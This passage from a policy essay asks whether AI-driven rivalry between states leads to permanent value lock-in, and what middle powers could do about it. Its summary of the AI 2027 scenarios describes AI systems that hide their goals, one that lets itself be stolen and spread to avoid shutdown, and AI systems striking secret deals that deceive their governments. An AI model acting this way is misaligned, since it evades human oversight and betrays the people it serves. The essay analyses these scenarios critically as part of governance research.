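The Cold War may also be a poor guide, because both superpowers needed their people. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles. Companies and governments that keep people in charge of decisions become slower and more expensive than competitors that don't, so each has a reason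 to hand more decisions to AI. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to change the laws, and a government that taxes those companies has less reason to listen to voters. People could permanently lose control without a coup or any AI system seizing power.

A country that grows a third more slowly than its rival falls behind faster when growth rates are high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two economies start at the same size, and one country insists that people review important decisions, which cuts its growth from 3% a year to 2%. After ten years, its economy will be about 9% smaller than its rival's, which many voters would accept. If AI raises the two rates to 30% and 20%, its economy will be less than half the size of its rival's after ten years. Human review that the country could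 sustain for decades at the slower rates would then endanger it.

If this happened everywhere, the rivals might keep their flags and founding documents while their AI systems pursued the same aims, mainly growth and military security. No government could safely change course alone, but they could still do it together by agreeing to keep people in charge. The result would therefore become lock-in only if such an agreement became impossible or the people who wanted it lost the power to make it.

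The argument depends on how strong the competition is. A country with a comfortable lead, or one whose neighbours cannot attack it, can tolerate some inefficiency. People may also keep ownership of the companies and use their own AI systems to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how much human influence a country would lose for a given amount of automation.

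### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act is a small test case. It requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, to keep records, check their data for bias and make sure a person can overrule the system. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices in August 2027. In July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

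The delay partly fits the argument about competition. It followed years of complaints that regulation was holding European companies back, including a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The postponed duties are meant to keep people in control of decisions about other people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects competition to erode that control.

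Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The Union postponed the duties by 16 and 12 months without abolishing them, and the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's earlier ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour remains.

The delay shows that rich democracies will put off a protection when it looks costly and difficult to apply. It does not show that Europeans have stopped valuing the protection, or that their law is turning into American or Chinese law. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the Union postpones the duties again, competition will be a much more convincing explanation.

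### Why rivals may stay different

Rulers copy a rival's drones more readily than its constitution, because they need people to accept their right to rule, and adopting a rival's political system could undermine that acceptance. The Chinese Communist Party claims that only it can lead the country, so it could not adopt contested elections without giving up that claim. An American president who cancelled an election because China seemed more efficient would lose the basis of his own authority. This restraint weakens if automated police let rulers govern without popular consent, although rulers and officials may still believe in the doctrine that brought them to power.

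Language also keeps societies apart. Models give different political answers in different languages, and much of a country's law, literature and political argument exists mainly in its own language. An Egyptian and a Korean who use the same assistant will probably still draw on different traditions. AI translation makes those traditions easier to share, so it may weaken this protection over time.

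Having an enemy can widen differences as well. In 1954 the American Congress added the words "under God" to the Pledge of Allegiance, largely to set the country apart from atheist communism. Rivalry could also push the country to live up to its own principles. In 1952, in a brief for the case that later ended legal segregation in schools, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation gave communists material for propaganda. But during the same years, the federal government also adopted some of the habits it condemned, such as investigating the loyalty of its own employees.

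These are good reasons to expect official doctrines to survive a long rivalry. They are weaker reasons to expect citizens to avoid the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a government can keep its doctrine and its language after its citizens have stopped mattering to it.

### Closure inside each bloc

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) imagines a lasting rivalry that protects nobody. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight constantly over the land between them. They are so evenly matched that two of them together could not conquer the third. Their doctrines have different names, but the societies they support are almost identical.

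All three governments benefit from the war. It uses up goods that might have made people comfortable enough to think for themselves, and gives everyone a reason to obey. It also keeps citizens from meeting foreigners and discovering how similar they are. Separate states no longer provide any of the benefits that Hume and Gibbon saw in them. A dissenter who escaped from Oceania would find the same kind of police in Eurasia, and nobody can learn from a neighbour's institutions because all three states have the same ones.

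Orwell's Party still needs many people to watch everyone else, as real police states did. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and relied on a far larger number of informants.

AI could do much of this work at little cost. Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that American students spoke about 16,000 words a day, which is roughly 21,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a government could use a model to analyse everything a person said for about $8 a year, or everything said by a population the size of East Germany's for about $123 million. The government would also have to record and transcribe the conversations and deal with many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 16,000 innocent suspects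 a day, which a regime could accept if it did not mind punishing innocent people.

Part of such a system already exists. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined an app used by police in Xinjiang. The app was connected to a system that flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and officers then had to investigate them in person. The software chose many of the suspects, but the regime still depended on people to question and detain them.

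Automated police that obeyed a ruler would also free him from depending on local officials who might refuse to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had thousands of armed police and soldiers ready, but the local leadership held back, and the marchers went home unharmed. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Events abroad mattered as much as hesitation at home. Hungary had opened its border with Austria that September, giving East Germans a way out, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to use his troops to save the regime. A government that wanted to make its rule permanent would therefore have to deal with outside pressure as well as revolt. Nuclear deterrence would protect it from invasion, however badly it treated its own people. North Korea comes closest to this today. The Kim family has ruled since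 1948, through two successions and a famine, but it still depends on human guards and on trade with China, either of which could fail.

The next table uses invented figures to show why both kinds of pressure matter. Suppose that each year a regime has a 3% chance of losing power through internal causes and a separate 1% chance of losing it through foreign pressure.

| Yearly risks (invented figures) | Time until the regime is as likely to have fallen as not | Chance of lasting 100 years |
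|---|---|---|
| 3% internal, 1% external | 17 years | 2% |
| 3% internal, no external | 23 years | 5% |
| No internal, 1% external | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.05% internal, 0.05% external | 693 years | 90% |

Loyal AI police would protect this regime much more than nuclear weapons alone, but even a small remaining danger from abroad would probably end it within a few generations. If three closed states each faced only the 1% external risk, and their risks were independent, the chance that all three lasted a century would be about 5%. If each faced the two tiny risks in the last row instead, the chance would be about 74%. A world of only closed states would therefore be fragile until governments had nearly eliminated both kinds of risk.

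Deterrence discourages military attack, but it does not remove every foreign threat to a regime. Foreigners can still broadcast, shelter exiles, attack surveillance software or smuggle in an open-weight model that answers questions the national system refuses. Rulers may also fight over who commands the automated police, and a software flaw could disable the whole force at once, which a faulty update could not do to human police.

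Peaceful relations between rivals could also remove some outside pressure. In December 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not seeking regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such a policy makes war less likely, and a government that feels safe may also be less harsh at home. The policy would help close both societies only if the two sides went much further and agreed to stop sheltering each other's dissidents or to keep foreign ideas away from each other's citizens.

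### A peace that nobody could revise

Rivals have divided a territory by belief before. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed most princes of the Holy Roman Empire to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The treaty did not recognise Calvinism, although some princes later adopted it. The treaty kept an uneasy peace until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The settlement that ended the war in 1648 recognised Calvinism too.

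The princes could break the Peace of Augsburg because nobody was strong enough to enforce it. This led to a terrible war, but it also kept a bad clause from lasting forever. Modern treaties are just as easy to leave. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences after giving six months' notice.

An AI system could make a treaty much harder to escape. Suppose two powers designed an enforcement system together and built chips that would run only software the system approved. It could watch data centres for secret projects, refuse to help either side break the agreement, and control enough machines to stop anyone who tried. Its designers would have to make sure it understood the terms correctly and protect it from later changes. This protection would reassure both sides at first, but it would also prevent them from correcting a mistake they discovered together.

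Such a treaty could preserve two sets of values by giving each power its own territory and forbidding interference, or it could have the enforcement system apply a blend of both sides' values everywhere. A blend would leave the world with one set of values, even if it may sound more tolerant, and societies that had no part in the negotiations would live under it too. Dividing the territory would keep more variety but would fix who lived under which doctrine. If the treaty also stopped people from moving, it would be stricter than the Peace of Augsburg.

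### The treaties in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, includes treaties of this kind. Its American company is OpenBrain, and its Chinese company, DeepCent, stands for several real ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story shows roughly what they thought was most likely to happen, and stress that they hope it does not. The scenario has two endings.

In the ending where OpenBrain races ahead, both countries' AI systems secretly have goals of their own. They persuade the two governments to end an arms race by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly keep the peace and benefit humanity. Its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two systems. New chips ensure that only Consensus-1 can run, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

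In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds a system loyal to a small American committee. The Chinese system, still disloyal to its government, negotiates a treaty with the American one and secretly betrays Beijing in return for resources in space. Around 2030, protests and a drone-assisted coup bring down the Communist Party, and the United States effectively controls the world government that follows. The two rival systems have produced a single political order that neither the Chinese government nor its citizens agreed to.

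In a later scenario, written in 2026 with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's help, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. OpenBrain's system, Agent-4, learns that it may be shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal it, then publishes itself and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including India, Brazil and Russia. They run it in their own data centres and believe they can unplug it at any time. All the copies work for the same hidden goal, even though each country seems to have its own powerful AI system.

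The United States tries to compete by offering other countries 15% of its AI computing power if they open their data centres to inspectors. After a drone attack on an American data centre and threats of nuclear war, three AI systems make a deal. The Chinese system will receive half of the resources in space and Agent-4 a quarter. The last quarter will go to an American system that serves the United States and its allies. Human governments learn of a treaty to stop the arms race, but only the most senior American officials know about the division of space.

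In the scenario, the governments first have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, because inspectors can verify this by looking. Over the next year, factories produce chips that run only Consensus-1, which is designed here to enforce the treaty and the secret bargain. Research resumes at a limited speed. In later decades, the American system helps to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space.

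Neither scenario is evidence that events will go this way. Both assume that AI systems can make promises that bind their successors, that people cannot tell what the systems want, and that a treaty can control nearly all advanced chips. People could reject a secret bargain if they could check the enforcement system's goals for themselves, and they might be able to resist it if large numbers of chips remained uncontrolled.

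According to the later scenario's notes, its main writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He could not tell whether the problems reflected a real feature of the world or his own lack of imagination. A peace that protects many nations does seem difficult, for at least one reason. The treaty needs an enforcer strong enough to restrain the largest nation, and whoever influences the enforcer's design gains more than the treaty gives anyone else.

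### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The actual negotiations are far more modest. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held AI talks with China just before Xi Jinping's summit in Washington in September 2026. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the Americans announced plans for a direct line to report incidents. The White House also said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

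On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government as other possible subjects. The Chinese foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which would involve many more countries than a deal between two powers.

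Even the warning channel is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

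Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a separate round of the dialogue. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

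Competition continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

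On the public record, the dialogue concerns incidents and safety, not political values or the division of the world, and neither government has announced a plan for AI to enforce an agreement between them. Both governments have committed to keeping AI under human control, which would rule out an enforcement system that people could not overrule. But that commitment is so far only in general terms, and a future treaty on dangerous AI might need inspections and controlled chips that someone could later use for other purposes.

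### Which endings amount to lock-in

Whether a lasting rivalry ends in lock-in depends on how many sets of values survive and whether anyone can still change them, and the number of governments does not determine either.

| Ending | Result | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy each other's methods, but their citizens keep real influence | Open to change | Elections, protest, migration, foreign examples |
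| Competition makes every government serve the same aims, and citizens lose their influence | Global lock-in, if the governments can no longer agree to change course | A joint agreement, while people can still demand one |
| Some blocs close and others stay open | Local lock-in in the closed blocs | Outside pressure on the closed blocs, and politics in the open ones |
| Every bloc closes around its own doctrine | Several local lock-ins | Very little, if AI prevents revolt and governments block foreign influence |
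| Every bloc closes around the same doctrine, as in Orwell's novel | Global lock-in without a single winner | Very little, for the same reasons |
| A permanent treaty divides the world between different doctrines | Several local lock-ins, except where people can still change their own government | Domestic politics, if the treaty permits it |
| A permanent treaty imposes one blend of values on everyone | Global lock-in | Nothing, unless the enforcement system accepts amendments |
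| A treaty limits weapons and accidents, and its members can amend it | Open to change | Ordinary politics and renegotiation |

The world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* counts as global lock-in because its doctrines differ only in name. Imitation and closure are therefore more dangerous together than separately. If rivals first grew alike and then closed themselves off, the world would end up with one permanent set of values without any conquest.

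Closure of some blocs seems the most likely of these dangers, because it requires no agreement between rivals, several governments already want it, and some of the tools are in use. A permanent AI-enforced settlement looks much further away, since the two governments have not yet agreed on who their points of contact would be. Imitation is the hardest to judge. Rivals already copy one another's AI methods, but the European delay is only weak evidence that competition is changing what societies value, and the Cold War suggests that official beliefs can resist such pressure for decades.

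## What governments could do to keep several value systems alive

A government can decide which AI systems its citizens and ministries use, with whom it shares them, and what rules apply to them, even though few governments can stop a superpower from pulling ahead or a neighbour from closing itself off. These decisions are easiest to make in order, starting with what the government wants to protect.

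### Deciding what to protect

Pluralism between states is easier to achieve because rulers benefit from it themselves. It requires each country to have a model that expresses its official values and that no foreign power can change or remove. Pluralism within a state is harder because the government has to let citizens use foreign models and models that its opponents have altered, even though these may take users from a system that taxpayers paid for and some will repeat foreign propaganda.

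The aims conflict when a government blocks foreign models to save its own. If it cannot have both, it should put its citizens' freedom first. An open society can still decide to build a national model later, but people in a closed one may never get the chance to reopen it. MacAskill takes a similar view of the future in general in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He would aim for "viatopia", his term for a condition in which people can still steer toward something better. He prefers this to aiming for any particular ideal society because, he says, philosophers' utopias soon look terrible. He compares it to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

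The policy is failing if officials start to cite national values as a reason to limit what their own citizens may ask.

### A national model or an adapted one

Training a model from scratch lets a country choose the training text and avoid inheriting a foreign developer's leanings. That matters most where another government's media supply much of the text in the national language. A modest model is affordable, as India's EKA-1 shows, but people may not use it. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* reports that Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, had reached less than 4% of the French market, while ChatGPT held about 80% of the consumer chatbot market worldwide in July 2025. An early sign of failure would be civil servants pasting their work into a foreign assistant on their own phones.

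Adapting an open-weight model costs much less, though Chatham House warns that relying on one may still leave a middle power dependent. A cheap precaution is to give two unrelated models, perhaps one Chinese and one American, the same post-training and compare their answers. If their answers to political questions differ, at least one model has probably kept a leaning that the country did not choose. The comparison won't reveal any leaning the models share, and it is much less useful if one developer trained its model on the other's answers.

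For political values, adapting published foreign models is the better use of a small budget, because post-training can change much of what a model says about politics. Adaptation will no longer be enough if foreign developers stop publishing good models.

### Sharing a model with other middle powers

Several countries could jointly fund one base model, and each could then post-train its own assistant. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, an opinion article in Arab News, argues that shared infrastructure would free as much as 70% of the money now spent on the original training for post-training and distribution. The assistants would be less independent, however, because a flaw in the shared model would reach every member. The group should therefore keep at least one unrelated model in service.

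Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers the most ambitious version, a shared model that could match the best American ones. He estimates that it would cost roughly $500 billion, including about $80 billion to keep the support of voters and industries, for example through cheaper electricity. He calls this "effectively a package of bribes". He sees little strategic use in a model that stays a few months behind the American ones. It would not help if Washington withheld its best systems, and if Washington did not withhold them, importing them would be cheaper.

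That argument is strong for military and economic power but much weaker for political values. A citizen who asks how other countries hold elections does not need the world's most capable model.

Supporters of joint projects can overstate what members would bring. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. That count can include Canadians who have worked in California for years, and Canada would have to persuade them to return.

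Leicht worries most that Washington would buy members off one at a time, with data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and data centres, with no way to take them back if they defect. Brookings would instead make access to the shared model depend on continued contributions. Leicht's proposal would bind members more tightly, but it would also trap a country whose voters had good reasons to leave. If members start making separate deals with Washington, the project is at risk of failing.

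### Buying from several suppliers

A country can also rent models from several foreign companies and keep the ability to switch. This gives it immediate access to the best systems and requires only a second contract and some staff time. But a company cannot guarantee a service that its government may forbid. Fortune (2026) reported that when the United States lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only security, but a foreign ministry that rented the model would have had trouble finding out whether the changes went further.

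Contracts should therefore require notice of changes and let the buyer keep using an older version for a time. The suppliers should also answer to different governments, because one export order could stop two American companies from supplying the buyer at once. Washington's partners have accepted the general principle of diversification. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine others, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration that calls for reducing excessive dependencies through "diversified and trusted supply chains" (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). If "trusted" comes to mean American or allied, however, members could add suppliers that still answer to the same governments.

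The simplest test is to switch off the main supplier's system for a day. If a tax office cannot work without it, the contract with a second supplier offers little protection.

### Limiting the leader's advantage

None of these measures stops one country from becoming strong enough to overrule the rest. To prevent that, governments would have to limit how quickly the leading country advances. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that twenty countries and the European Union have called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the statement, and the signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. These countries evidently agree more about the danger than about political values, so they could plausibly agree on a safety treaty but are less likely to agree on a shared model.

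A treaty could limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model without permission. MacAskill suggests a limit of 10²⁷ operations in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A fixed limit would soon become too loose. If better methods tripled what developers could do with the same computing power each year, then after three years the limit would permit models that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing power as it allows. His draft therefore lets the organisation in charge adjust the number. A limit also delays useful research, requires inspections and rewards anyone who cheats successfully.

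Governments could also threaten to disable the leading country's data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A more elaborate proposal would spread this power among many states. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few remote sites and develop AI there. About 30% of the member states, acting together, could switch the computers off. If someone captured the organisation itself, states with the necessary weapons could bomb the sites.

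This would give smaller countries a power they lack today, and no host government could shield a dangerous project by refusing to vote. But a 30% minority could also threaten to switch off computers that hospitals depend on to win an unrelated dispute. The sites would have to stay vulnerable to attack, and a strike on them could start a war. Hidden chips or a refusal to admit inspectors would show that the arrangement was breaking down.

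### One multinational project

The main alternative to rival systems is a single project with divided control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why such a project might become necessary. Whoever builds AGI first decides what values it follows. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a world government that nobody voted for. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider this possible but not certain. They conclude that this risk makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the first project, under temporary terms. They stress that other considerations might outweigh this, and call the note a work in progress that MacAskill does not plan to continue.

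Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Other countries, including China, could buy in. Those that stayed out but gave up frontier training would get cheap restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade.

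The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as limits on the values the AI may follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

MacAskill and Hadshar use a calculation to show why divided control helps. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders have to cooperate to take over the project, the chance that all four want to rule that way is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation appears with the comments in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026).

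But under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need only the American leader's approval, so the risk for those decisions stays at 20%. The calculation also ignores common causes, such as a political movement that brings would-be autocrats to power in every member country. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, raised this danger in the comments, noting that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home.

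Enforcing and amending the treaty would also count as major decisions. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block either, including enforcement against itself. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These are sensible precautions, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run. Unless the chips kept the decrypted model hidden, whoever controlled the data center might copy it.

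MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a coalition captures most of the moral diversity that a global democracy would. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only 80. But this comparison measures the number of people represented, not the range of their outlooks. None of the nine founders is in Africa, Latin America or the Muslim world, and adding another 100 million voters from rich democracies would not bring in the outlooks missing from the coalition.

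Talking to Wiblin, MacAskill concedes a "huge tension" between the proposal and his worries about concentrated power, but says the likely alternative to a joint project is an American one. He argues that any democracy might turn authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together. This is a persuasive argument for a joint project if one project is going to win anyway, but it gives no reason to merge rivals that could otherwise have remained independent.

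### Dissenters and defectors

Whether a joint project or a national system protects a dissident better depends on which government threatens her. An aspiring dictator might take office in a member country of the joint project. Under MacAskill's draft, the members could forbid AI loyal to any one person or country, and each government would have a reason to insist on this. If the country had a purely national system instead, weakened courts and a divided parliament might be the only restraints on it.

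A dissident would be worse off under the joint project if she objected to something that all the members believed, because there would be no rival frontier system outside it. Only governments would vote, so minorities without a state, such as the Sámi, would have no seat. The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would also keep the project from helping dissidents in those countries. Central control of chips could be even worse. The proposal for a shared off-switch includes monitoring every exchange between AI systems and the outside world, so a dissident could no longer ask an AI system a question in private.

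Rival systems protect dissenters if at least one open country takes in exiles and lets people abroad use its models. As long as several such countries survive, rivalry seems safer for dissenters than a merger. The next table compares what happens if a participant breaks its commitments.

| Arrangement | Effect of one defection |
|---|---|
| Separate national or adapted models | Other countries keep their systems |
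| Several foreign suppliers | The buyer switches, if it has practised |
| Shared middle-power model | The others lose money, staff and data centres, but can keep copies of the model |
| Limits on training | A secret violator gains a lead over everyone who complied |
| Multinational project | A small founder's exit changes little, but the United States could seize half of the computers |
| Shared off-switch | Members can disable the computers they know about, at the risk of war |

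### Rules inside each system

Whatever the international arrangement, each country also has to decide how its own AI systems treat disagreement. User choice is the most direct protection. A law could require phones and office software to offer several assistants and let users move their saved conversations between them. Companies would lose some convenience and security, and people may ignore the option. Google began offering Android users in Europe a choice of search engines in 2020, yet it still handles about nine-tenths of European searches. Choice matters even if few people use it, because they can switch when an assistant changes for the worse. This protection fails if every assistant offered runs on the same underlying model.

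Developers can also publish the values they want a model to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. MacAskill points out that a handful of people inside AI companies now choose these values for hundreds of millions of users. He would give models broadly helpful social tendencies without having them promote a particular moral view. Wiblin replies that many people would dislike an assistant that weighs their requests against its makers' idea of virtue. A published specification lets people see what the makers intended and choose another model, though it cannot settle that disagreement. Parliaments should require the specification to cover hidden instructions and filters too, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

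Outside auditors can check whether the model follows the document. They need access to the version that citizens use, including its filters, and the right to publish results without the government's approval. A ruling party should not be able to dismiss the auditors on its own. Auditing costs money and creates another way for secrets to leak. The clearest warning sign is a model that passes its audit but treats government critics differently in public use.

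Finally, governments could grant permissions that expire. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, shows that this can work even against the strongest member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States accepted temporary terms in 1964 that gave it 60.1% of the votes but required new talks. The terms that took effect in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40% and took management away from an American company.

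But Washington still needed its partners then, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and the satellites were useless without ground stations abroad. MacAskill's draft would replace its temporary terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. By then, the leading government might have superintelligence and no longer need to bargain with anyone. The "definitive" terms could then create the lock-in that the temporary ones were supposed to prevent.

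Legislatures can also turn a temporary power into a permanent one. The US Congress attached an expiry date to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after repeated extensions. A better rule would make an AI system's authority end automatically unless a new parliament voted to renew it. Officials would also need a way to work without the system, because otherwise no parliament would dare let its authority lapse.

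### A country of 20 million

Suppose a democracy of 20 million people can spend $200 million a year on AI, or $10 per person. It wants to keep its own political values without limiting its citizens' choices. All budget figures here are invented.

The country cannot afford Leicht's project. If the European Union, Canada and Australia divided $125 billion a year equally among their roughly 520 million people, each person would pay about $240. At that rate the country would owe $4.8 billion a year, 24 times its budget. It could train a modest model from scratch, but one adapted from an existing model would probably be better.

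The government therefore spends $120 million on adapting and running two open-weight models from different countries, including collecting text in the national language. It spends another $50 million on two foreign services under different governments, for work that needs the best models. Auditors receive $15 million. The last $15 million goes to a base model shared with other middle powers, on condition that the country can keep a copy if it leaves.

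Parliament could publish the values that the public AI assistant should follow and authorise the assistant's use for two years at a time. Every ministry could work without its main AI supplier for one day a year. Citizens would remain free to use any foreign model, even if most prefer ChatGPT.

After an election, a new government might tell the developers to make the assistant defend the ruling party. The change would breach the published document, and the auditors would report it. Voters could use another assistant to see what the government had removed. But a large enough parliamentary majority could rewrite the document, replace the auditors and ban foreign models. The rules would mainly expose the attempt and slow it down, giving courts, journalists and voters time to act.

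The country should change the plan if its adapted models fall so far behind that businesses and the army cannot rely on them. It would then have to join a larger coalition or accept more dependence on one superpower. It would have little influence over whether the superpower's lead kept growing, so it should put part of its diplomatic effort into seeking limits on that lead.

### Warning signs

A single sign rarely proves that a safeguard has failed. Several signs under the same condition, or one that persists through two major model releases, would justify changing policy.

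| Condition | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The systems differ in values | Rival models give increasingly similar answers about how rulers should gain and lose power | Repeat the same questions in the same languages after each release |
| The systems differ in values | A model starts refusing criticism of a foreign government whose laws do not apply to the user | Request protest leaflets about several governments |
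| The systems are independent | A national model's base weights change to a rival's | Compare published weights, tokenizers and model cards |
| The systems are independent | Several countries' systems fail, or begin making the same unusual error, on the same day | Keep joint records of outages and errors |
| They keep their users and power | A ministry cannot work without its main foreign supplier | Switch the supplier off for a day |
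| They keep their users and power | A supplier's government makes access depend on leaving other AI partnerships | Read contracts and trade agreements |
| They keep their users and power | The leading country withholds its best models while its share of world computing power grows | Track releases, export rules and chip deliveries |
| The order stays open to change | A government blocks foreign models or punishes people for using altered ones | Test access from inside the country and follow court cases |
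| The order stays open to change | A temporary AI power becomes permanent, or auditors lose access | Follow parliamentary votes and audit reports |
| The order stays open to change | A treaty puts AI in charge of enforcement and gives its members no way to amend the rules | Read the amendment and withdrawal clauses |
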